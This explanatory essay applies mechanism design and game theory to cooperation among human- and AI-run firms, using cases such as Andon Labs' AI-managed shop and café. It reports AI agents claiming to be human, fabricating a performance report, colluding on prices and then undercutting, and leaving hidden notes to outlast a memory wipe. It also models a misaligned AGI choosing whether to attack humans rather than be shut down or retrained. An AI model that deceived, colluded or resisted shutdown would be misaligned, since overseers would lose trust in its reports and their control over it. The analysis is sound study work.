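# Designing rules for stable cooperation among competing firms run by people and by AI

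## Firms run by people, firms run by AI, and the theory used to design rules for them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing rules under which self-interested parties do what the rule-writer wants. Radio spectrum auctions are among its best-known products, but the theory also applies to cooperation between competitors. For example, banks on a shared payment network all gain when each protects its own systems against intrusion, but any one bank gains more if the others pay for protection and it doesn't. Within one country, a government can usually solve this problem with a law and inspections. Between states, or between firms operating in many jurisdictions, there may be no one to enforce the rules, so they must be rules that every party prefers to follow.

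A multipolar scenario is a future in which many actors of comparable power coexist and none can dictate to the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he contrasted it with a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the top, such as a world government or a single dominant AI. Under a singleton, the outcome depends almost entirely on that body's aims. In a multipolar scenario, it also depends on how the actors respond to one another, so it could be bad for all of them even if each has tolerable aims.

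Some of those actors may be AI-run firms, meaning businesses in which AI systems make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI development. The third stage is agents that act for a user over several days, and the fifth is systems that function as entire organisations. By late 2026 a few people had already tried letting AI run small businesses.

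### A shop, a café and a start-up under AI management

The most closely watched cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents (programs built on a language model that plan and act over many steps with little supervision) by giving them real businesses to run. The company began with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* lists seven, with a little over $14,000 in total sales, and describes how the company monitors the agents for deception, power-seeking and scams on customers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent running a machine at Anthropic's offices lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let the staff talk it into steep discounts.

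The company's next project, in April 2026, was a shop called Andon Market. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, and instructions to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. Human attendants greet customers and restock shelves.

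Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, says in Fortune (2026) that there are zero human "decision-makers". *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on Andon Market's website, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turns to a "Board" when it gets stuck. But a clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot excerpted in *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that he was practically running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

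The shop's first dismissal, in August, is the decision with the fullest public record. One worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI agent, had written an attendance policy months before and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but the lateness continued. People at Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the legal employer of everyone in the shop, on guaranteed pay, so an employment contract at Andon Market is a contract with a company that people own. Most of this account comes from Andon Labs, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the start-up,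 which is a reason to discount the reported successes more than the reported failures.

The shop has not made a profit. By mid-September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI providers bill, according to an SFGate reporter whom Slashdot quoted. Even that balance probably overstates how well the shop is doing. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves almost nothing from the $40,000 drop to cover two full-time wages, stock and tokens. Unless sales were much better than the reporter saw, Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills from another account.

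The café that the company opened in Stockholm in mid-April had a better start. Its agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, drew up a list of registrations and deadlines from the lease, advertised for baristas and hired two. The café took in more than $4,000 in fourteen days, by the company's account as relayed in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona also sold a customer 300 free-coffee codes for $952, and took $317 from a start-up that wanted its name on a pastry. According to the company, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that they would probably explode. Sales had fallen by 12 November, when Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't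 turn a profit* that most days bring fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of them Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in.

For his podcast *Shell Game*, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI, a company with himself and an AI agent as joint chief executives. Other agents headed technology, sales and personnel, and the one human intern reported to an agent. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the agents, working in a highly structured setting, produced a working prototype of an app within three months. They also made things up, and whatever an agent had invented stayed in its memory as fact. The technology chief once delivered a detailed report of a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Ratliff estimated that a tenth of what the agents told him was invented. He had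 to check their claims and also keep prompting them, because they generally stopped working otherwise. When he joked about a company retreat, however, they exchanged over 150 messages in two hours to plan it. As of May 2026, the app had some users and the company had no revenue.

AI systems can already do a good part of a manager's work, but each of these firms still depends on people to put up the money, sign the contracts and catch the mistakes. It is hard to say how long that will last. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, every model failed in late 2024, and Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline in May 2025. By the end of that year the leading models were running a physical machine at a profit, according to a French account of the company's work, *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*. The gain may not carry over to shops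 soon, because a shop has far more rent and wages to cover than a vending machine. Even so, AI-run firms could become numerous before they become good at business. In September 2026 the company opened Pion, the platform behind its businesses, to outsiders on a waiting list, while conceding that its own projects on Pion still lose money, as the Russian site iXBT reported in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

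### Games, equilibria and social dilemmas

In economics, a game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists describe a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it may face. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does, by its own standards, under a given combination of the players' strategies.

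Suppose two firms, A and B, share a payment network. Each can spend $6 million on a security precaution that is worth $4 million to each firm. If both pay, each gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 (in millions of dollars). If only one pays, it gets 4 − 6 = −2 and the other gets 4. If neither pays, both get 0. Paying counts as "cooperating" and not paying as "defecting". The table lists firm A's payoff first in each cell.

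| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 2 either way, and since B faces the same numbers, both defect and both get 0. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. (It is often called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.)

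An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Going from 0, 0 to 2, 2 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, but neither firm can bring it about alone. A social dilemma is a game in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The two-player case in the table is the prisoner's dilemma.

The test for a Pareto improvement covers only the parties in the table. If the two firms were rival sellers and "cooperating" meant keeping prices high, the same numbers would apply to a cartel, and the table would leave out the customers who paid those prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a similar case among AI-run sellers in a simulated market, where one model suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

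It is also not entirely clear what payoffs to put in the cells for an AI-run firm. Developers build AI agents to optimise, which should make them ideal subjects for this kind of theory, but Hadfield and Koh point out that training leaves it unclear what a particular agent is optimising. They compare the problem to an incomplete contract, in which a principal (the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts) cannot write down everything it wants. They add that even slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow in equilibrium, where everyone's best choice depends on everyone else's. Luna's instructions were to make a profit, but an economist who entered profit as its payoff would not have predicted that it would spend months warning a worker who was late three times out of four.

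### Choosing the rules to get the outcome

Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that have that outcome as their equilibrium, whereas game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out what the players will do. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what the parties do or report into an outcome and payments. Leonid Hurwicz laid the foundations of the field from 1960 on. Eric Maskin worked out which goals a designer can hope to reach in equilibrium, and Roger Myerson showed how to find the best rules when the parties hold private information. The three shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics.

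In the table, for example, a fine of 3 for skipping the precaution makes cooperating the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a cooperating rival, defecting now brings 4 − 3 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Against a defecting rival, it brings −3, less than the −2 from cooperating. Both firms therefore cooperate, each gets 2, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 2 would work, because defecting would otherwise gain a firm 2. Economists call such rules incentive compatible, meaning that each party does best by acting as the designer intends or, where the rules require information, by reporting it truthfully.

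The arithmetic is easy because it leaves out the hard part, which is making sure that someone can see which firm paid and that someone can collect from the firm that didn't. Without a collector, the payoffs go back to what they were. Where there is no authority over the firms, the designer has to find something else that lowers a defector's payoff by more than 2.

The theory was not designed for firms that make false reports without a motive, as AI-run firms may do. Incentive compatibility removes the motive to lie, but HurumoAI's claimed 40% gain may well have been a falsehood with no motive behind it, which a rule rewarding honesty would not have prevented. Designers who rely on what AI-run firms report about themselves will therefore need some outside check on the reports, even where nobody would gain from a false one.

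### What "stable" asks for

Cooperation is stable when no party or group of parties gains by leaving or cheating, and when the arrangement survives the entry of new firms and ordinary mistakes. This is a much stricter condition than equilibrium, which rules out only gains that one party can make by itself. Mutual defection in the original table is an equilibrium, but both firms would gain by switching to cooperation together, since each would get 2 instead of 0. Similarly, cooperation among many firms can fail if two members would gain by quitting together and forming a smaller pact, even when no member would gain by quitting alone.

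Entry is a problem because a newcomer has agreed to nothing. It benefits from everyone else's precautions without paying for any, which is the position that scores a 4 in the table, and platforms like Pion could make newcomers cheap to set up. Error is a problem because strict rules can be brittle. If the two firms replaced the fine with a threat never to cooperate again after a single missed payment, that threat might hold for a long time between firms that never make mistakes. But Luna lost track of a policy it had written itself, and with managers like that, somebody will sooner or later miss a payment by accident and end the cooperation for good.

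A designer who wants stability in this full sense starts by working out who the players are and which game they are in, since a solution to a social dilemma can be useless in another kind of game. The next step is to work out what any set of rules could achieve, given what the parties know and can hide. Only after that does it make sense to choose how to hold the parties to cooperation, whether through repeated dealings and reputation or through contracts, mediators and programs that can read one another's code. This choice takes extra work for AI-run firms, because a penalty deters only if someone with assets answers for the firm. It also takes extra work for agreements between rival AI developers or between states, which may have no court with authority over them. The designer then has to ask whom the cooperation harms, beginning with the customers, and finally test the rules on both AI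 agents and people before anyone depends on them.

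## Working out who the players are and which game they are in

Any rule works by changing somebody's payoffs, so a designer has to know whose payoffs to change and what those payoffs are now. That requires a model of who the players are, what each wants, what each can see, and how fast each can move. All of these are harder to determine when AI runs the firms.

### Who counts as a player

A designer who treats Andon Market as one player assumes that at least three parties act as one: Andon Labs, which owns the shop; Luna, which manages it; and Anthropic, which developed the model Luna runs on. If the shop were fined for breaking a rule, Andon Labs would lose the money and could rewrite Luna's instructions. Luna would respond to the fine only if its training and instructions made it act to protect the shop's balance. If the fault lay in the training, only Anthropic could correct it, but Anthropic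 would lose no money from the fine.

Their goals also differ. An owner usually wants profit, while a developer sells the same model to many rival firms and gains little from any one firm's success. The AI manager's goals are the least certain. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose much as a textbook economic agent would, and other work that casts doubt on whether the models have stable preferences. Checking a set of rules against several guesses about the manager's goal is safer than relying on one.

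Firms usually know a rival's prices but not whether it took a precaution inside its own systems. An AI manager may also have some control over what it will know later. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent could gain an advantage by not recording something, and that Claude, in a safety test, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself because it expected a memory wipe. Speed determines who moves first. An AI manager can change a price in seconds, so an owner who checks once a month will be reacting to hundreds of decisions at a time.

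Because AI systems can be copied, it is hard to count the players. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law-review article on conflict between humans and advanced AI, suggest that millions of copies of one system are best described as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Two shops don't meet that test just by running on the same model, since each is instructed to make money for a different owner. They may still make the same mistakes at the same time. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors don't cancel out across the economy as independent errors do. They compare this to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

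### When owners choose what their agents want

An owner can also choose an AI agent's preferences, at least in part. A party to a negotiation has long been able to gain by delegating the bargaining to somebody who needs a deal less, but the choice of human negotiators is limited. An AI agent's preferences can be adjusted more freely. Hadfield and Koh therefore describe a "preference selection game" with two stages. In the first, each owner chooses a reward function, the measure of success that its agent will try to maximise. In the second, the agents bargain over a surplus, the gain that a deal would create.

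To see how this can go wrong, suppose two firms could make a deal worth 10 in total. Each owner can choose a flexible agent, which accepts any share, or a stubborn one, which rejects anything less than 7. Two flexible agents split the 10 equally. A stubborn agent paired with a flexible one gets 7. Two stubborn agents would need 14 between them, so they make no deal.

| | B's agent is flexible | B's agent is stubborn |
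|---|---|---|
| **A's agent is flexible** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A's agent is stubborn** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each owner wants to be the only one with a stubborn agent. If A chooses a stubborn agent first and B can see the choice, B does best to choose an agent that gives way, and the deal goes through on terms that favor A. If they choose at the same time, both may choose stubborn agents and lose the whole 10. In the equilibrium where both owners follow the same strategy, each picks a stubborn agent with probability 2/5. Then 16% of deals fail, and each owner gets 4.2 on average instead of 5.

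Finer control over the agents makes a worse result possible. If the owners can set any minimum, both demanding the full 10 is also an equilibrium, because an owner whose rival demands everything gets nothing whatever it does. This is the extreme case of the "race to the bottom" that worries Hadfield and Koh. Rules about how the agents bargain would come too late to prevent it, since the owners have already chosen the agents. A trading platform could instead limit the minimums owners may set.

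### The precaution game

Suppose five firms share a payment network, three run by people and two by AI systems. Each firm may take a precaution that costs it 3 and gives 1 to every firm, itself included. If *k* of the other four firms comply, a firm gets *k* + 1 − 3, or *k* − 2, by complying and *k* by defecting, so defecting is better by 2 whatever the others do. Each firm gets 2 if all five comply and 0 if none does. A lone defector gets 4 and a lone complier gets −2.

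This is the prisoner's dilemma again with more players. Each precaution costs 3 and creates 5 in value, but the firm that pays for it gets back only 1, a net loss of 2. A fine above 2 on each defector would make paying the better choice, as it did for two firms.

So would a change in who makes the decisions. A decision-maker that controlled *m* of the firms would pay 3 for each precaution and get *m* back. If copies of one AI system ran the two AI-run firms and really acted as one player, they would still lose 1 on each precaution, so they would defect, though the temptation would be half what it was. With three firms they would break even, and with four they would comply without any rule at all. (A single decision-maker in charge of four out of five firms could also do less welcome things, such as raise their prices.)

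### When the same precaution makes a different game

Small changes in how the precaution works turn the dilemma into another game. Suppose an intruder who gets into any one firm can reach all of them, so the precaution is useless unless all five take it. It still costs 3, and each firm gets 5 if everybody complies and nothing otherwise. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If the other four comply, a firm nets 2 by complying and 0 by defecting, so it complies. If any of them defects, the firm would lose 3 by complying, so it defects too. Full compliance and full defection are both equilibria.

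Or suppose one firm's precaution protects everybody, as when one firm writes a software fix that all can use. Each firm then gets 5 if at least one complies and 0 if none does, and complying still costs 3. This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each wanting the other to swerve. A firm prefers to comply if no other firm will (2 rather than 0), but would much rather another firm did (5 rather than 2).

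| Number of other firms that comply | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precaution game:** comply | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Precaution game:** defect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Stag hunt:** comply | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| **Stag hunt:** defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chicken:** comply | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Chicken:** defect | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A fine of 2.5 solves the precaution game but not the stag hunt or chicken. In the stag hunt, a firm that expects even one other firm to defect will still defect, because the fine costs 2.5 and a useless precaution costs 3. In chicken, a firm that expects another firm to comply gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by defecting and only 2 by complying, so four firms still defect and pay the fine. Raising the fine above 3 would fix the stag hunt. In chicken, it would make all five firms comply, and they would spend a total of 15 on protection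 that one firm could provide for 3.

The opposite is true of promises. In the stag hunt, believable promises from every firm are enough, but a firm should comply only if it sees more than a 60% chance that all four others will. That means about an 88% chance for each of them if their choices are independent. In the precaution game, promises change nothing, since a firm that believes them still gains 2 by defecting. In chicken, a firm's promise to comply gives the other four a reason not to, so the firms need a rota or a payment to whichever firm does the work. Without either, firms that can only choose at random would each fail to comply 88% of the time, and more than half the time nobody would comply.

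The type of game also determines how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose each of two AI managers overlooks a precaution one time in ten. In the stag hunt, where the network needs both managers to take the precaution, both do so 81% of the time if their errors are independent and 90% of the time if the managers are copies that always err together, so copying helps a little. In chicken, where one AI-run firm does the work and the other is its backup, independent errors leave the network unprotected 1% of the time and identical errors 10% of the time. A designer might therefore want every firm to use the same model in a stag hunt but require different models in chicken.

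### A model of conflict between humans and advanced AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, apply this kind of diagnosis to a conflict with far higher stakes, between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as systems at least as capable as people at most economically valuable work and able to pursue long-term plans. They assume that such a system is misaligned (its goals differ from those its makers intended), can reason about what others will do, and has moderate power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, while a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system falls in the wide range between them, with some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out conflict would be risky for it.

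The players are "AIs" and "humans", each treated as a single decision-maker. Either can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have other goals. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
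| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side ignores it (5000 rather than 3000) or attacks (1000 rather than 0). Both therefore attack and get a total of 2000 rather than the 6000 they would get by ignoring each other, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

In Salib and Goldstein's account, current law contributes to these payoffs. An AI system is the property of the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would do better to replace it with one that shares 80%, and if the old system resisted, the authorities would side with the company. The company benefits from the shutdown, while everyone the AI might see as a threat shares the risk of retaliation. The AI can't lawfully earn or keep anything for its own purposes. Neither side has much reason to stop at a limited attack,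 since the survivor could regroup and strike back. Threatening the AI with punishment adds no deterrence, because it already expects the worst humans can do to it.

### Why a right not to be harmed isn't enough

One possible remedy is to give AI systems basic negative rights, such as the right not to be deleted and the right not to have their goals altered, though owners could still make them work all the time. Humans then choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

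| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

In this table the remedy partly works. Humans exploit the AI, the AI obeys because a payoff of 1500 is better than 1000, and nobody attacks. But humans are safe only while they keep exploiting the AI. If they chose to ignore it instead, its best reply would be to attack, for a payoff of 5000.

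However, the result depends on the exact numbers. Granting the right in effect transfers some amount *t* from humans to the AI. The AI needs more than 1000 to prefer obeying, and humans need to keep more than 3000 to prefer exploiting to ignoring. If a one-sided attack was worth *X* before the right existed, both conditions can hold only if *X* is above 4000. Salib and Goldstein show that when *X* is 3999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer produces peace.

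They also doubt that an AI would trust humans to honor the right. Every gain to the AI is a loss to humans, who could take the right back whenever it became a burden. If humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to strike while they still could. If the AI expects humans to go back on their word, both sides are back in the game shown in the first table.

### How small trades change the game

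Salib and Goldstein's own remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But contracts for ordinary trades could still be useful. For example, an AI might supply a vaccine design in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. The payoffs from one such trade, with the buyer's first, are as follows.

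| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays, seller delivers** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Buyer doesn't pay, seller delivers** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Neither performs** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, cheating is profitable and the trade never happens. A contract makes a cheater pay damages and legal costs, so both sides do what they agreed and each gets a payoff of 3. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue for harm protects it from threats presented as offers.

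The payoff of 3 from a trade is much smaller than the 5000 from an attack, but trades can go on indefinitely and an attack ends them. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5001. The choice between trading and attacking then looks like this, where *V* is the value to each side of the whole series of trades.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
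| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | *V*, *V* |

If *V* is above 5000, each side prefers to trade as long as the other does. Unlike the negative right, this does not make humans worse off overall, since each trade benefits both sides. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the resulting game is a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

The trust needed to trade depends on *V*. Trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will also trade exceeds 1000/(*V* − 4000). When *V* is 5001, that chance must exceed 99.9%, so a side would have to be almost certain that the other will trade. The required chance falls to 50% when *V* is 6000, which takes 2,000 trades, and to 10% when *V* is 14,000. Peace therefore becomes possible at the threshold of 1,667 trades, but becomes likely only with much more trade.

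Two of Salib and Goldstein's assumptions favor cooperation. First, they ignore discounting, on the grounds that it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3000, less than the 5000 from an attack. The discount factor condition for repeated dealings makes this precise. Second, they fix an attacker's total at 5000 however much it has already earned, as though a successful attack wiped out its past gains. That is hard to accept, since a vaccine already delivered doesn't disappear when a war starts. This second assumption matters most if the trading has a known end. In their appendix's three-round example, each round of cooperation pays 4 and a one-sided attack pays 10. Cooperating throughout brings 12, but a player that attacked in the last round and kept the 8 it had already earned would end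 up with 18.

### Testing the premises

Real conflicts rarely have only two players, and the human side of this one may not be a single player. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an advanced AI would face particular companies and states, each with its own incentives. Salib and Goldstein reply that modelling states as single players is standard in the study of war, and that copies of the first AGI might well act as one. This is a fair defence of treating the AI side as one player. But on the human side, in their own account of the shutdown decision, one company takes the gain and everybody else shares the risk. That is a social dilemma among humans, and contract rights for AI systems would not remove it.

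The same draft questions whether humans and AI would meet as strangers. By the time an AGI exists, AI systems will probably be running parts of supply chains and power grids, and a war would damage both sides. The draft changes the payoffs to reflect this. With moderate integration, peace is worth 3500 to each side, but the AI can still get 4000 from a one-sided attack, so it attacks, and humans do the same in self-defence. With deep integration, where the AI depends on human labour and infrastructure, peace is worth 4000, while a one-sided attack would bring the AI only 3000, or humans only 2000. This makes the game a stag hunt without any new legal rights. The numbers are invented, as are Salib and Goldstein's, but the comparison suggests that dependence can provide some of the incentive for peace that their article expects law to provide, and that modest dependence may not be enough to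 prevent war.

Salib and Goldstein also concede that the starting point could be a stag hunt or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of the three to escape. But a remedy for the hardest case doesn't necessarily suit the others, as the fine of 2.5 showed.

Another objection comes from the realist school in international relations, which holds that states obey international law only when it suits them. If law can't constrain the sides in a conflict this large, granting legal rights changes nothing. The reply is that companies, judges and police mostly follow domestic law, and that even a law with no effect on payoffs could help each side learn what the other intends, which is valuable in a stag hunt. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI is still weak enough for humans to dominate. Sharing the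 gains from trade would then be a believable sign of good faith, because humans would be giving up gains they could have kept.

Another worry is that humans will soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that it makes sense to hire someone slower than you if your own time is worth more elsewhere. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable time, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Likewise, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, however good it was at the job. Salib and Goldstein admit that this fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, because it would then do better to take the energy and let people starve.

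### A large or growing gap in power

The most serious objection is that one side may become much stronger than the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that contract rights are useless against a high-power AI. For less powerful AIs, they argue, whether the AI would win a war matters less than whether winning would be worth more to it than trading. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% of the total from war, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

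In this example, peace is still possible when one side is much more powerful, but the weaker side gets worse terms. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, war would be worth 76% to it and 4% to humans, so a peace deal could leave humans with between 4% and 24%.

A growing gap is harder to deal with, because humans who expect to end up with at most 24% may prefer to fight now for 40%. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade makes the total larger, whereas a negative right only divides it. On these figures, ignoring what humans earn in the meantime, the total would have to grow by at least two-thirds before the AI became that strong. Their answer holds if trade enriches people faster than it strengthens the AI, but nothing in the model guarantees this, since the AI could spend its earnings on chips or weapons.

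To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. It might have to log how it uses computing power and share copies of itself with regulators. Penalties would depend on how far a breach helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if it had harmed no one yet. Humans could also make attacking them less worthwhile, for example with an off switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. These measures would help most while the gap was small. A fine deters an AI only while it needs the courts and the trades they protect, and it would need them less as it grew stronger.

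Salib and Goldstein still think that rights would reduce the danger on balance, because without rights conflict with a moderate-power AI is "practically assured", and at worst rights would delay it. They recognise that a delayed conflict could be worse, since humans might have had some chance against the AI at its original strength. Whether rights reduce the danger therefore depends largely on how likely conflict would be without them. Suppose an early conflict would do 50 units of damage and a late one 100, and rights would prevent the early one but leave a 40% chance of the late one. If the early conflict were otherwise certain, rights would cut the expected damage from 50 to 40. If its chance were only 30%, rights would raise the expected damage from 15 to 40.

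## What a set of rules can and cannot achieve

The fine of 2.5 works in the precaution game because the designer knows what the precaution costs each firm and what it is worth. Usually only the firms know that. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) points out that a government that already knew the best outcome could pass a law ordering it. A designer without that knowledge has to get it from the parties, who may do better by hiding it. Theorists have worked out quite precisely how this limits what rules can achieve, and some of their results rule out goals that look modest.

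### The revelation principle

Nobody could check every possible mechanism, from sealed bids to months of haggling. The revelation principle reduces the search to direct mechanisms, in which each party reports its private information once and a published formula turns the reports into an outcome and payments. This works because any result that some mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a direct mechanism in which telling the truth is an equilibrium.

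*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives a short, informal proof. It starts with any equilibrium of any game and adds a coordinator who asks each party for its private information in confidence, works out what that party would have done in the original game, and does it on the party's behalf. The outcome is the same as before. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if the lie were true, so the original game would not have been in equilibrium. For example, if bidders in an auction offer two-thirds of what a contract is worth to them, the coordinator asks for their true values and bids two-thirds of those values for them. The bidders then have nothing to gain by also understating their values to the coordinator.

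Few real institutions work as direct mechanisms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) describes them as a tool for analysis, with which a researcher finds the best direct mechanism and then translates it into a more realistic one. The principle is just as useful for showing that a goal is out of reach, because if no truthful direct mechanism can achieve it, no auction or negotiation can achieve it in equilibrium either.

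All this assumes that the parties play an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) shows that the revelation principle fails for traders who reason only a few steps deep about one another's choices. Nobody knows whether AI managers reason that way, so the limits that follow may not be exact for AI-run firms.

### What designers ask of a mechanism

Designers usually want an efficient outcome, meaning the one with the greatest total value to the parties. They also want incentive compatibility, which has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, truth-telling is a dominant strategy, which means it is a party's best choice whatever the others report. In the weaker, Bayesian version, truth-telling is best on average, given what each party believes about the others and provided they are truthful too. Because the weaker version depends on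 beliefs, and Hadfield and Koh note that there is little research on whether AI agents have stable or well-calibrated beliefs, designers have a particular reason to prefer the stronger version for AI-run firms.

Voluntary participation means each party, knowing its own private information, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. Budget balance means the parties' payments add up to zero, so the mechanism needs no subsidy and leaves no surplus.

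These requirements conflict. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, William Vickrey showed in 1961 that no rule for negotiating trades can at once make honesty a dominant strategy, do without a subsidy and always reach an efficient outcome. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet later achieved efficiency and budget balance with the weaker kind of incentive compatibility, but some parties could expect to lose by taking part. A government can make those parties take part, but nobody can in a multipolar scenario, so voluntary participation is the requirement a designer is least able to drop.

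### Paying for a shared monitoring facility

Suppose the five firms on the payment network consider building a facility to detect which of them skipped the precaution. It costs 12. The firms value it at 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1, a total of 15, so they should build it, but each firm knows only its own valuation.

The firms could each report how much they value the facility and split the cost in proportion. If all were honest, each would pay 80% of its value and everyone would gain. But firm 1 could report 4 instead of 7. The reports would still cover the cost of 12, and its bill would fall from 5.6 to 4. If firm 2 also lowered its report, from 4 to 3, the total would be only 11 and the firms wouldn't build the facility, even though all of them would have gained from it under honest reporting.

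The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed separately between 1961 and 1973, breaks the link between the value a firm reports and what it pays. The firms build if their reported values total more than 12, and each pays an equal share of 2.4. A firm whose report changes the decision is "pivotal" and pays an extra charge equal to what the change costs the others. *Efficient Auctions With Common Values* (2018) explains the payment in an auction the same way, as the marginal effect of a bidder's presence on the other bidders.

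| Firm | Value | Value minus share of cost | Total for the other four if built |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7 | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| **2** | 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| **3** | 2 | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| **4** | 1 | −1.4 | 4.4 |
| **5** | 1 | −1.4 | 4.4 |

Only firm 1 is pivotal. Without it, the other four wouldn't build, because they would lose a combined 1.6. Firm 1 therefore pays an extra 1.6, or 4 in total, for something it values at 7. The last column is positive for every other firm, which means the rest would have built without that firm, so it pays nothing extra.

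No firm gains by lying. Firm 1's charge of 1.6 depends only on what the others report, so it could avoid the charge only by reporting less than 4, which would stop the project and forfeit its gain of 3. Firm 5 loses 1.4 from the project and would like to stop it. To do so, it would have to claim that the facility would do it more than 2 of harm, and it would then pay 4.4 for the others' losses.

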